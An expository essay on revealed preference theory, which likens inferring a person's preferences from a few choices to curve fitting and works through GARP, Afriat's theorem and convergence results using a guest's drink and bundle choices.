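# Inferring a complete preference function from a few observed choices

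## The problem and its likeness to curve fitting

Preference inference is the task of working out what a person prefers from what the person chooses. The evidence is usually limited to a few purchases or survey answers, but people mostly want to know about choices the person has not faced yet. Economists call this approach revealed preference. It goes back to Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. Most economists never fully adopted his programme, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts. People also make such inferences without any theory. By 18 months, children can watch someone make several choices and infer that this person's tastes differ from their own, according to the developmental research that *Learning Structured Preferences* builds on in modelling the skill mathematically.

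### Choices, rankings and numbers

Suppose Nora is staying with a host who can offer tea, coffee, cocoa, lemonade and water. These drinks are the *alternatives*, a term for anything a person can choose, such as a bundle of goods, a lottery or a state of the world. On Monday the host offers tea or coffee, and Nora takes tea. On Tuesday the tea has run out, and she takes coffee rather than water. On Wednesday the host offers tea, cocoa and lemonade, and she takes cocoa. Records like these, which list both what was on offer and what the person picked, are *choice data*. They need to include what was on offer because we can infer little from Nora's choice of coffee without knowing that the other option was water.

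The host wants to know Nora's *preference relation*, a ranking that specifies, for any two alternatives A and B, whether A is at least as good as B for her, written A ≽ B. She strictly prefers A if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and she is indifferent if both hold. A preference relation *rationalises* the choice data if, in every observed choice, what Nora picked ranks at least as high as everything she passed over.

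A preference relation is *complete* if it ranks every pair of alternatives, including pairs that nobody ever offered. Five drinks make ten pairs. Nora's three choices compare four of them directly: tea with coffee, coffee with water, cocoa with tea, and cocoa with lemonade. Most theories also assume transitivity (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C). Cocoa ranks at or above tea, tea at or above coffee, and coffee at or above water, so the host can infer the ranking of three more pairs (cocoa and coffee, cocoa and water, tea and water). The last three pairs all involve lemonade. Nora chose cocoa over lemonade, but the host can't tell whether she would take lemonade over tea, coffee or water. Anyone who writes down a complete ranking has therefore added something that her choices did not supply.

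Nora may also not have a complete ranking herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that someone who knows which of five objects she likes best has no need to rank the other four. A person can fill some of these gaps with a little thought. She could fill others in more than one way, and perhaps some she can never fill. For example, she may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. So a blank in the host's table can mean either that he has not seen Nora choose or that she has not yet formed a preference, and a method that always returns a complete ranking will fill both kinds of blank in the same way.

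A *utility function* assigns each alternative a number, with higher numbers for preferred alternatives. Nora's could assign 4 to cocoa, 3 to tea, 2 to coffee, 1 to water, and some number no higher than 4 to lemonade. Many other sets of numbers in the same order would also work. Such numbers can represent a ranking exactly only if the ranking is complete and transitive. They add no information to the ranking, but they are convenient because one can write the function as a formula over features of the alternatives, such as how sweet or hot a drink is, and then apply it to a drink Nora has never encountered. The problem then resembles curve fitting in statistics.

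### Fitting a curve

*Regression* means estimating, from a set of paired observations (x, y), a function that predicts y from x. The analyst picks a family of functions with some adjustable parameters, picks a measure of error, and then sets the parameters so that the error is as small as possible. The most common measure is the sum of the squared gaps between the predicted and the observed y, and minimising it is the method of *least squares*. Wang and Ji (2025), in *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis*, take six flats near their university, with floor areas from 45 to 78 square metres, and fit a straight line to the monthly rents:

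rent = 82.6 × area + 228.4 (in yuan).

The line predicts a rent of about 4,358 yuan for a flat of 50 square metres. This is *interpolation*, a prediction between observed points. The line also predicts about 1,880 yuan for a flat of 20 square metres, which is *extrapolation*, a prediction outside the observed range. Both predictions use the same arithmetic, but the second depends entirely on rents continuing in a straight line through sizes that nobody sampled.

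Now suppose that Nora, who is a patient guest, rates five glasses of lemonade with one to five spoonfuls of sugar, on a scale with no fixed top or bottom. Her ratings are 1.0, 2.2, 2.8, 4.1 and 4.9. The least-squares line is

y = 0.09 + 0.97x.

It misses every rating slightly, the worst by 0.20, and the squared errors add up to 0.091. A fourth-degree polynomial does better. With rounded coefficients it is

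y = −4.6 + 9.69x − 5.25x² + 1.26x³ − 0.104x⁴,

and it passes through all five points exactly. Between the points it hardly matters which of the two the host uses. At two and a half spoonfuls the line gives about 2.5 and the polynomial about 2.4, and nowhere between one and five do they differ by much more than 0.3.

At seven spoonfuls, the line predicts 6.88 and the polynomial predicts −12.3. The polynomial needs large terms of opposite sign to pass through small irregularities in the ratings, and these terms nearly cancel between one and five spoonfuls. Outside that range they cancel less closely. At x = 7, the fourth-power term contributes about −250 and the cubic term about +432. The polynomial's perfect fit is little evidence for it, since some fourth-degree polynomial passes through *any* five ratings at these five points. Statisticians call the range of possible data sets that a model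 could fit well its *flexibility*. The line has little flexibility, so its close fit is at least mildly informative.

None of this shows that 6.88 is right. Nora may find seven spoonfuls too sweet, though nothing in her five ratings suggests it, and then the line would be wrong too.

The polynomial *overfits*, meaning that it follows accidental features of the sample, which improves the fit but worsens predictions for new cases. The ratings look like a line with some wobble, which may give the straight line an advantage here, but a polynomial can overfit even when the data come from a polynomial. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018), a review, demonstrates this with sets of 100 points between x = 0 and x = 1, some generated from a straight line and others from a tenth-degree polynomial, with added random *noise*, or variation in y that has nothing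 to do with x. The review fits polynomials of degree one, three and ten to each set and uses them to predict new points between 0 and 1.2. The tenth-degree fit came closest to the original data but made the worst predictions, even when a tenth-degree polynomial had generated the data, because 100 noisy points were too few to determine its eleven coefficients. With 10,000 points, it predicted best up to about x = 1.05, but its predictions deteriorated quickly beyond that.

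The standard safeguard is an *out-of-sample test*, in which the analyst fits the curve to part of the data and scores it on the rest. This catches a good deal of overfitting, but it covers only new cases of the same kind as the old ones. A host who holds back the glass with three spoonfuls and predicts it well has learned very little about the glass with seven.

*Regularisation* changes the fitting by adding a penalty for complexity to the measure of error, so a more complex curve is chosen only if its better fit outweighs its larger penalty. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses a penalty that grows with the order of the term. For a polynomial whose coefficient on xʲ is wⱼ, the penalty is the sum of γʲwⱼ², where γ is greater than 1. With γ = 2, adding this penalty to the sum of squared errors for Nora's ratings gives the line a score of about 2 (0.09 for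 its errors, 1.89 for its coefficients) and the polynomial a score of about 332, all of it from the penalty. If the ratings had curved sharply, the higher terms could have reduced the error by more than they added to the penalty.

Wilson corrects the older advice to keep models small. He argues that flexibility does no harm if the fitting procedure favours simple solutions among those that match the data. In his experiments, a fifteenth-degree polynomial with a penalty on complexity predicted as well as or better than both a plain quadratic and an unpenalised fifteenth-degree polynomial, on three problems and at every sample size he tried. The preference for simple curves is still an assumption about the world, but it is now built into the penalty on each curve instead of the choice of which curves to permit.

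### The analogy, term by term

| Curve fitting | Preference inference | In Nora's case |
|---|---|---|
| A position x | An alternative | Tea |
| A data point | An observed choice | Tea, when coffee was also on offer |
| The curve | A utility function | A number for every drink |
| Noise | An error of choice | She reaches for tea and picks up the wrong cup |
| The family of curves allowed | A theory of preference | "The sweeter the drink, the better she likes it" |
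| A prediction at a new x | A predicted choice | Lemonade or water |

*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2020) describes an experimenter, Alice, who offers a subject, Bob, one pair of alternatives after another and wants to approximate his preference over the entire set of alternatives. In one version, Bob always chooses in line with his preference, and Alice looks for a ranking that rationalises every choice, much as the fourth-degree polynomial hits every point. In the other, Bob sometimes picks the worse alternative but picks the better one more than half the time, and Alice looks for the ranking that fits best overall. An assumption about how preferences turn into choices, errors included, is called a *choice model*. Errors are like the noise in curve fitting if they go either way and tend to average out over many choices, which systematic mistakes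 do not.

The family of curves is where most of the work gets done. Without any restriction on it Alice learns nothing, since complete indifference between all alternatives would rationalise whatever Bob did, as Chambers and colleagues note. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, puts economic theories and machine-learning methods on one scale by the size of the family they search. Her example concerns lotteries. The analyst wants to predict a lottery's certainty equivalent, the sure payment that a person considers just as good as the lottery. One classic theory allows only functions of the form

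certainty equivalent = (p₁z₁^α + … + pₙzₙ^α)^(1/α),

where the z's are the prizes, the p's are their probabilities, and α is a single number that describes the person's attitude to risk. With α = 1 a lottery is worth its average prize, and a lower α means more caution.

Suppose someone values an even chance of 100 or nothing at 25. Then α has to be 0.5, so this single observation lets the formula give a value for every other lottery. A one-in-ten chance of 100 comes out at 1. The accuracy of these values depends on the theory, which does not allow for people who misjudge probabilities. Someone who treats one chance in ten as if it were two in ten would value that ticket at 4. A large family of functions, such as the one a random forest searches (a machine-learning method that sorts lotteries into many small groups and averages the values within each), assumes nothing about risk and could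 fit this misjudgment, but it needs far more observations.

### Where the analogy breaks

A choice shows which alternative a person prefers, but not how much they value each one. Someone who names 25 as the sure amount worth the same to them as the lottery has fixed α exactly. Someone who only chooses a sure 30 over the same lottery has shown that α is at most about 0.58, and even that assumes the theory is right and the choice was not a mistake.

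An inferred utility can never be checked against its true value. A prospective tenant can ask what the 20-square-metre flat costs and see how far off the fitted line's prediction was, but nobody can look up Nora's utility for lemonade. Her next choice is only further evidence about it.

There may also be no single stable function behind the choices. Tastes change, and on one view reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people construct their preferences when someone asks about them. The same entry describes a polite dinner guest who declines the last apple in the basket but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. No strict ranking of "apple" against "nothing" fits both choices.

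## What a finite set of choices determines

Suppose for now that Nora makes no mistakes and her tastes don't change. Each choice is then perfect evidence of what she prefers, and the only problem is that there are so few choices. Most of the theory for this case is about shopping, because a shopper picks from infinitely many bundles and we can tell from the prices exactly what else she could have bought.

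Suppose Nora buys tea and cocoa from a shop that sells both loose, in any fraction of a scoop. The bundle (4, 1) is four scoops of tea and one of cocoa, and prices of (1, 2) mean one coin for a scoop of tea and two for a scoop of cocoa. In the first week the prices are (1, 2) and she buys (4, 1). In the second week they are (2, 1) and she buys (1, 4). She spends 6 coins each week.

### What a purchase reveals

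If Nora buys a bundle x when another bundle y would have cost the same or less, then x is at least as good as y for her. Economists say that x is *revealed preferred* to y. In symbols, the condition is p·x ≥ p·y, where p stands for the prices and p·x is the total cost of x.

The bundle (2, 2) would have cost 6 coins in either week. Nora could have afforded it both times but bought something else, so both of her purchases are revealed at least as good as (2, 2). But (1, 4) would have cost 9 coins in the first week, and (4, 1) 9 coins in the second. She couldn't afford either one when she bought the other, so we can't rank them from these purchases.

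A purchase shows only that the buyer considers the chosen bundle at least as good as the others she could afford. Nora had to choose one bundle, but she may have been just as happy with another. Complete indifference therefore fits any data, because someone who likes all bundles equally never passes over a better one. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, make the same point with a utility function that gives every bundle the same number.

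The analyst has to exclude this case by assumption. A weak assumption that suffices is *local non-satiation*: arbitrarily close to any bundle, there is another that the person strictly prefers. It also lets the analyst infer strict preferences. Suppose Nora bought x when y cost less. Then she could have afforded every bundle sufficiently close to y, and she strictly prefers at least one of those to y. Since she likes x at least as much as that bundle, she strictly prefers x to y.

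### When purchases contradict each other

With the prices swapped, Nora buys (4, 1) at prices (2, 1) and (1, 4) at prices (1, 2). She spends 9 coins each time, when the other bundle would have cost 6. A locally non-satiated preference relation must rank (4, 1) strictly above (1, 4) to rationalise her first purchase, and the second requires the opposite ranking, so no such relation rationalises both.

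Samuelson's original condition, the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, forbids two-way conflicts like this one. It misses longer ones. Suppose the shop also sells coffee, and for three weeks Nora buys a single scoop of something for 2 coins:

| Week | Price of tea | Price of cocoa | Price of coffee | Nora buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Tea |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Cocoa |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Coffee |

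A shopper buys tea one week when cocoa is cheaper, cocoa another week when coffee is cheaper, and coffee in a third week when tea is cheaper. Any two of these choices are compatible, but the three together form a cycle. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) also uses a three-step cycle to show what the weak axiom does not rule out.

The economist Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition to chains of any length in 1950. The version now in common use, which allows for indifference, is the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP. A bundle x is revealed preferred to z through a chain if x is directly revealed preferred to some y, y to the next bundle, and so on until z. GARP requires that if x is revealed preferred to z, directly or through a chain, the person did not buy z when x would have cost strictly less. Nora's original two purchases satisfy GARP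 because neither is revealed preferred to the other.

For longer records, *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) recommends a fast procedure by the economist Hal Varian. It lists the direct comparisons, adds every comparison that follows from a chain of them, and then looks for a purchase that reverses any comparison on the list.

### Afriat's theorem

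Anyone who always buys the best affordable bundle, and always wants a little more of something, will satisfy GARP. It is less obvious that GARP is the *only* thing this behaviour implies. Samuelson and Houthakker had assumed that the analyst knows what the person would buy at every possible price. The economist Sydney Afriat (1964), in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, worked from a finite list of purchases, which is all that anyone ever has. His theorem, in its modern form, covers a finite list of bundles xᵢ that a person bought at positive prices pᵢ. These four statements are equivalent:

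1. Some locally non-satiated preference relation rationalises the purchases.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers Uᵢ and λᵢ, with every λᵢ positive, such that for every pair of purchases i and j

   Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ).

4. Some continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function rationalises the purchases.

A function is *concave* if its value at any mixture of two bundles is at least the same mixture of their two values. Its graph bends downwards or stays straight, so extra scoops never bring increasing returns.

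In the third statement, Uᵢ is the utility of the bundle the person bought at purchase i, and λᵢ is the utility of one more coin to spend at that point. Demuynck and Hjertstrand derive the inequality from this reading. If Nora buys some tea and some cocoa and her utility function is smooth, the last coin she spends on each must bring the same utility, since otherwise she would move a coin from one to the other. The slope of her utility function in the direction of each good is therefore that good's price times a common factor λᵢ. The right-hand side of the inequality is the tangent at xᵢ. The graph of a concave function never rises above its tangents, so the utilities of the other bundles must lie on or below this one.

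The inequalities also work as a recipe, because anyone who has found suitable numbers can write down a utility function straight away:

U(x) = the smallest of the values Uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(x − xᵢ), over all purchases i.

Each purchase i defines a linear function of the bundle x, Uᵢ + λᵢpᵢ·(x − xᵢ), and U(x) is the smallest value these functions take at x. At a purchased bundle xⱼ, the function from purchase j equals Uⱼ, and the inequalities keep the others at least that high, so U(xⱼ) = Uⱼ. Any bundle x that Nora could have afforded at purchase i cost no more than xᵢ, so pᵢ·(x − xᵢ) is zero or negative and U(x) is at most Uᵢ. Therefore, no bundle she could afford had higher utility than xᵢ. U is increasing because all prices and all λᵢ are positive, and it is concave because the minimum of several linear functions is always concave.

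The remaining step, from GARP to the numbers, is the hard part of the theorem. Dziewulski and colleagues build the numbers one purchase at a time. If we set ties aside, the absence of cycles lets us order the purchases from best to worst so that Nora never bought a lower one when she could have afforded a higher one. The top bundle can have any U and any positive λ. Each later bundle gets a U low enough to satisfy all the ceilings so far, and then a λ large enough to put its own ceiling above the U of every higher bundle. Such a λ always exists, because every higher bundle cost more at the prices of the lower purchase.

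### Two answers from the same purchases

For Nora's two purchases, either bundle can go on top. At the first week's prices (1, 4) costs 3 coins more than (4, 1), and at the second week's prices (4, 1) costs 3 coins more than (1, 4). With both λ equal to 1, the inequalities are

U₂ ≤ U₁ + 3 and U₁ ≤ U₂ + 3.

Both U = (2, 0) and U = (0, 2) satisfy them. If t stands for scoops of tea and c for scoops of cocoa, the recipe turns the first pair into

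U(t, c) = the smaller of t + 2c − 4 and 2t + c − 6,

and the second pair into

U(t, c) = the smaller of t + 2c − 6 and 2t + c − 4.

| Bundle | Utility from U = (2, 0) | Utility from U = (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 4) | 0 | 2 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| (3, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | −3 | −3 |

Both functions explain both purchases. If Nora can choose between (4, 1) and (1, 4), the first function predicts that she takes (4, 1) and the second that she takes (1, 4). U = (0, 0) also satisfies the inequalities and makes her indifferent. With the swapped prices, the signs change and the inequalities become U₂ ≤ U₁ − 3λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 3λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when λ₁ and λ₂ are positive.

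This freedom extends beyond the example. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) states that if the data satisfy GARP and no chain of revealed preferences leads from one purchased bundle to another, some preference relation that fits all the data ranks the second strictly above the first. Among purchased bundles, the data therefore determine only the revealed comparisons.

The recipe's function has one ceiling for each purchase, so it gets longer as the data grow, like the fourth-degree polynomial that ran through all five of Nora's lemonade ratings. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2018), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, warn that functions of this kind tend to overfit for that reason, and that rationalising past purchases is easier than predicting new ones. Unlike the polynomial, the recipe can fail, because no suitable numbers exist if the purchases break GARP. But even if they satisfy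 it, we can't tell from the perfect fit which of the many fitting functions is Nora's.

### Why purchases cannot refute concavity

According to Afriat's theorem, if any locally non-satiated preference relation rationalises a finite set of purchases, then one with a concave utility function does too. These are the theorem's first and fourth statements, and they are equivalent even though the fourth looks far stronger. Polisson and Renou (2016) found this curious, and their paper *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'* gives a new proof that shows where the equivalence comes from.

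Another guest, Omar, likes to have a lot of one thing, and his utility function is t² + c². Six scoops of tea are worth 36 to him and three scoops of each drink are worth only 18, so the function is not concave. Pia, also a guest, cares only about the total number of scoops. Her utility function is t + c, which is concave because it is linear. Both spend all their money on whichever drink is cheaper. If the prices are equal, Omar buys only tea or only cocoa, while Pia doesn't mind how she divides her money, so she may do the same. Pia could therefore have made any purchase that Omar could make.

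Part of the reason is that Pia's purchase doesn't show that she was indifferent. Chambers and colleagues trace the whole result to this. Before Afriat, theorists wanted a utility function to reproduce a person's demand exactly, including all the ties. Afriat required only that the person's purchase be among the best options, and Pia's function meets that weaker requirement for Omar too.

The straight budget line also matters. At fixed prices, a shopper can exchange tea for cocoa at a constant rate, and Omar always finds one end of the line at least as good as anything in the middle. Suppose instead that both guests can choose only between six scoops of tea and a mixture of three and a half scoops each of tea and cocoa. Omar takes the tea (36 against 24.5) and Pia takes the mixture (7 against 6). Demuynck and Hjertstrand note that budgets that aren't straight lines make it possible to test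 *quasi-concavity*, the part of concavity that concerns only the ranking. Quasi-concavity means that a mixture of two bundles never ranks below the worse of the two. Economists also call such preferences *convex*. Forges and Minelli (2009), in *Afriat's theorem for general budget sets*, extended the theorem to a class of non-linear budgets.

### Better, worse and open

We may still be able to say a lot about bundles that Nora never bought. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to work out what the data imply about preferences without assuming a formula for the utility function. For any bundle, bought or not, Varian's method sorts the other bundles into those that must be better, those that must be worse, and those that could be either. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, describe the edges of the first two groups as bounds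 on the *indifference curve*, the line of bundles the person likes exactly as much as that bundle.

If we assume only local non-satiation, we can infer from Nora's purchases that (4, 1) and (1, 4) are each at least as good as the reference bundle (2, 2). We can't infer how any other bundle compares with (2, 2), and even (1, 1) could be better.

*Monotonicity* is the assumption that more of one good, with no less of the other, is always better. It implies, without any data, that (2, 2) is better than (1, 1). It also lets us extend Nora's choices to bundles she was never offered. Because (4, 1) is at least as good as (2, 2), (4.5, 1.1) must be better than (1.9, 1.9). Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis (2020) use this step in *Identification of preferences, demand and equilibrium with finite data* to infer preferences between unobserved pairs from a finite number of choices. Monotonicity is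 reasonable for tea, since Nora can store what she doesn't drink, but it would be a poor assumption about spoonfuls of sugar in one glass of lemonade, where adding more can make the drink worse.

Convexity implies that any mixture of (2, 2) with either (4, 1) or (1, 4) is at least as good as (2, 2). It also means that more bundles must be worse than (2, 2). For example, (2.4, 1) has more tea than (2, 2) but less cocoa. Suppose Nora liked it at least as much as (2, 2). By convexity, she would also like any mixture of it with (1, 4) at least as much as (2, 2). One such mixture is about (2, 1.86), which has the same amount of tea as (2, 2) but less cocoa, so by monotonicity it is worse. Therefore (2.4, 1) must be worse than (2, 2). The same is true of every bundle that would have cost less than 6 coins in both weeks.

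The bundles with up to six scoops of each drink form a square with an area of 36, which we can use to see how much each step contributes.

| What the analyst uses | At least as good as (2, 2) | Worse than (2, 2) | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity alone | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Monotonicity and the two purchases | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| Monotonicity, convexity and the two purchases | 22 | 6 | 8 |

The convexity assumption narrows the open region as much as the two purchases did. But Nora, like Omar, could shop at fixed prices for years without producing evidence against it. If her preferences, like his, are not convex, some of the comparisons settled by the assumption are wrong.

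Even all these assumptions don't determine how the bundle (3, 1) ranks against (2, 2). The two utility functions built from Afriat's numbers are both increasing and concave, but one ranks (3, 1) above (2, 2) and the other ranks it below. Crawford and De Rock accept that such bounds can be very wide when there are few observations, and they mention the common complaint that the method's restrictions are weak. Observing more purchases would narrow the bounds.

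The same reasoning can be used to forecast Nora's purchases. Suppose that in the third week both drinks cost one coin a scoop and Nora spends 5 coins. Both of her earlier purchases now cost exactly 5. If she bought (4.5, 0.5), that bundle would be revealed at least as good as (4, 1). But her first-week choice showed that (4, 1) is strictly better, because she spent 6 coins on it when (4.5, 0.5) would have cost 5.5. This argument excludes every bundle with less than one scoop of cocoa, and the same argument applied to her other purchase excludes every bundle with less than one scoop of tea. Nora will therefore buy between one and four scoops of each.

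If she spends only 4 coins, her earlier purchases do not help predict what she will buy. She could not afford either of them with 4 coins, and every division of the money between tea and cocoa, including all tea or all cocoa, is consistent with GARP.

A stronger assumption makes a forecast possible again. Preferences are *homothetic* if, at given prices, a person who has twice as much to spend buys twice as much of everything. On that assumption, Nora's purchase with 4 coins is four fifths of what she would buy with 5, so she will buy between 0.8 and 3.2 scoops of each. Ordinary purchases can refute homotheticity, though not convexity, and Varian worked out the test. Nora's two purchases pass it, but two purchases are weak evidence. A slightly weaker assumption lets purchases grow along a straight line that doesn't start at zero. Crawford and De Rock report that this version adds nothing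 testable to GARP unless the person shopped at the same relative prices more than once.

### What the numbers mean

U = (2, 0) ranks (4, 1) above (1, 4) but doesn't measure how much more Nora likes it, because U = (200, 0) fits just as well if both λ are 100. Demuynck and Hjertstrand give another version of Afriat's inequalities that uses a single number Vᵢ for each purchase. It requires only that Vᵢ ≥ Vⱼ if xⱼ would have cost no more than xᵢ at purchase i's prices, and Vᵢ > Vⱼ if it would have cost less. These conditions depend only on the order of the numbers, so any change of scale that keeps the order also satisfies them.

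The same goes for the whole utility function, because any strictly increasing function of U, such as 2U + 7 or U³, represents the same preferences. A utility function is *ordinal* when only the order of its values matters. Even concavity depends partly on which function is chosen to represent the preferences. Pia's t + c is concave and its cube is not, though both rank all bundles the same way. In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) make a related point about attitudes to risk. One utility function may describe them with a single convenient parameter, while another that represents the same preferences has no such parameter.

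Choices between lotteries can determine more than the order of preferences if we assume that a lottery's utility is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by probability. Suppose Nora likes cocoa best, then tea, then coffee, and finds tea for certain as good as a 70 per cent chance of cocoa and a 30 per cent chance of coffee. If we set coffee at 0 and cocoa at 1, tea must be 0.7. Cubing the three numbers would keep their order, but tea would become 0.343 while the lottery's average stayed at 0.7, so the two would no longer be equally good. We can choose only the zero and the unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Such a utility function is *cardinal*, and it makes the step from coffee to tea more than twice the step from tea to cocoa.

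This depends on the rule that a lottery's utility is the average of its prizes' utilities. Cubing the utility of every prize and lottery would keep the ranking of all the lotteries the same but break that rule. Because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, a utility of 0.7 for Nora can't be compared with a utility of 0.7 for her host.

Money can also supply a scale for utility. Economists call Nora's preferences *quasi-linear* if an extra coin to spend on other things is always worth the same to her. The most she would pay to swap one drink for another then measures the difference in utility between them. If she would pay up to 3 coins to have tea instead of coffee and up to 1 coin to have cocoa instead of tea, the first difference is three times the second. This is a strong assumption, because it implies that at given prices, once she has enough money for the tea and cocoa she wants, she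 would buy no more of either however rich she became.

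## When more choices would settle the rest

With five drinks, Nora's host could ask about all ten pairs and learn her whole ranking, apart from ties. He can't do that for bundles of tea and cocoa, because there are infinitely many. Her two purchases left part of the square of bundles unsettled, and more purchases would shrink that part. Whether it ever disappears depends on which bundles he asks about and which rankings he is willing to consider.

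Chambers and colleagues study this with Alice's experiment on Bob. After each answer, she picks any ranking that fits all his answers so far. Her rankings *converge* to Bob's if, whenever Bob strictly prefers x to y, all her rankings from some point on agree with him about x and y and about every pair close enough to them.

### Three conditions for convergence

The space of alternatives must be separable, completely metrisable and locally compact. Separable means that a countable list of alternatives comes arbitrarily close to all the others. Completely metrisable means that the space has a measure of distance under which no points are missing. Locally compact means that the space around each alternative resembles a closed and bounded region of ordinary space. Bundles of a few goods and lotteries over a few prizes meet all three conditions. The set of all continuous consumption plans over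 a year, with distance measured by the largest gap between two plans, is not locally compact because plans can differ in infinitely many independent ways.

The alternatives in Alice's questions must be *dense*, meaning they come arbitrarily close to every alternative in the space. An experiment that never offers more than six scoops fails this condition if the space includes larger bundles. Alice must also eventually ask about every pair of alternatives she uses.

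The last condition concerns the candidates, the rankings that Alice is willing to attribute to Bob. Each must be complete and continuous, so that a strict preference for x over y extends to all pairs close enough to them. Each must also be *locally strict*: if x is at least as good as y, then arbitrarily close to x and y there are alternatives x′ and y′ with x′ strictly better than y′. This rules out total indifference and indifference over a smaller range, such as that of a drinker who can't tell apart any two amounts of sugar between four and five spoonfuls. It does allow a single best amount of sugar, which local non-satiation forbids. The class of candidates must also be *closed*, meaning that if a sequence of candidates converges to some ranking, that ranking is a candidate too.

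Under these conditions, if some candidate fits Bob's answers at every stage, exactly one candidate fits all of them. Alice's rankings then converge to that candidate, however she picks them. If Bob's own ranking is a candidate, her rankings converge to his.

The proof starts with two different candidates, A and B. They must disagree about some pair, so suppose A ranks x at least as high as y and B ranks y strictly higher. Local strictness then guarantees a nearby pair where A strictly prefers the first option and B strictly prefers the second. By continuity, they disagree in the same way about every pair close enough to that one. Alice's questions are dense, so she eventually asks about one of these pairs, and Bob's answer eliminates A or B. Because the class is closed, the set of candidates that fit his answers shrinks toward one ranking, and it can't become empty as long as some candidate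 fits at every stage.

Alice can also test a narrower theory this way. If she suspects that Bob discounts future money at a constant rate, she can estimate his preferences within a wider closed class that contains this theory and see whether her estimates approach it.

The theorem doesn't bound how quickly Alice's ranking approaches Bob's, so the two could still be far apart after twenty answers, or twenty thousand.

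### A perfect fit that never learns

Closedness sounds like a technicality, but Chambers and colleagues show with a small example that it isn't. The alternatives are the numbers from 0 to 1, and Bob prefers larger numbers. Alice admits every locally strict ranking as a candidate. Her questions use numbers that come as close to 0 as you like, but never 0 itself. For any whole number k from 2 upwards, consider the utility function

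uₖ(x) = 1 − kx, if x is at most 1/k,

uₖ(x) = (kx − 1)/(k − 1), if x is greater than 1/k.

The function uₖ starts at 1 when x = 0, falls to 0 at x = 1/k, and rises back to 1 at x = 1. Suppose Alice has asked Bob about 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Then u₁₀ fits all his answers, because it increases from 0.1 to 1. But it assigns a utility of 1 to 0 and about 0.44 to 0.5, so it predicts that Bob would take 0 over 0.5, although 0 is his worst alternative.

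If Alice now adds questions about 0.01, Bob's answers rule out u₁₀, but u₁₀₀ fits them and is wrong about 0 in the same way. She can go on like this forever. The rankings converge to one in which 0 ties with every other number, while larger positive numbers are still better than smaller ones. That ranking is not transitive, since 0.2 ties with 0 and 0 ties with 0.8, but 0.8 is better than 0.2. It also isn't locally strict, so it is outside the class of candidates, which is therefore not closed.

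An infinite record would settle the matter, because Bob's true ranking is the only locally strict one that fits all the answers. Every wrong candidate eventually conflicts with an answer, but after any finite number of answers, others that are just as wrong still fit.

Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2021), in *Supplement to “Recovering Preferences from Finite Data”*, prove a more general result for transitive rankings of the same numbers. Whatever Bob's ranking is, Alice can fit his answers perfectly at every stage with rankings that converge to total indifference. The utility functions for these rankings order the tested numbers as Bob does, with values between −½ and ½, but swing up to 1 and down to −1 between each tested number and the next. As the tested numbers crowd together, so do the swings, until every number has others very close to it at both the top and the bottom of the ranking.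 The curve resembles the fourth-degree polynomial from Nora's lemonade ratings, except that it swings more often as the data grow.

So more data do not help if the class of candidates is too rich, and rankings that can swing like this have to be excluded. For bundles, it is enough to assume that more of every good is strictly better and that a weakened form of transitivity holds. The weakened form is used because ordinary transitivity can fail in the limit, as it did above. Another way is to bound how much utility each extra unit can add. The function uₖ falls at a rate of k before it rises, so no fixed bounds would admit uₖ for every k.

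### When Bob makes mistakes

If Bob sometimes picks the worse alternative, there may be no candidate that fits all his choices. Alice can then select the candidate that contradicts the fewest of them. Chambers and colleagues call this the *Kemeny-minimising estimator*, named after a measure of distance between rankings.

Suppose Nora has an ideal amount of sugar in her lemonade and prefers whichever of two glasses is closer to it. If she makes no mistake, each choice shows whether her ideal lies above or below the midpoint between the two amounts.

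| Spoonfuls in the two glasses | Nora takes | Implied ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | The sweeter | Above 1.5 |
| 1 and 4 | The sweeter | Above 2.5 |
| 2 and 5 | The less sweet | Below 3.5 |
| 3 and 5 | The less sweet | Below 4 |
| 4 and 5 | The sweeter | Above 4.5 |

No ideal fits all five choices. An ideal between 2.5 and 3.5 contradicts only the last one, and any ideal outside that range contradicts at least two. The estimator therefore returns a value in that range and treats the last choice as a mistake.

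With enough choices, this method finds the right ranking, provided that the person is more likely to pick the better alternative than the worse one in every pair. Suppose Nora picks the glass she prefers 80 per cent of the time, and a rival ranking reverses her true preference in 10 per cent of the pairs she might face. Her choices contradict her true ranking 20 per cent of the time. They contradict the rival 26 per cent of the time (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80), because the rate is 20 per cent on pairs where the two rankings agree and 80 per cent on pairs where they differ. Ten choices would include only about one pair on which the rankings differ. A thousand would include about a hundred, and Nora would follow her true ranking in roughly eighty of them.

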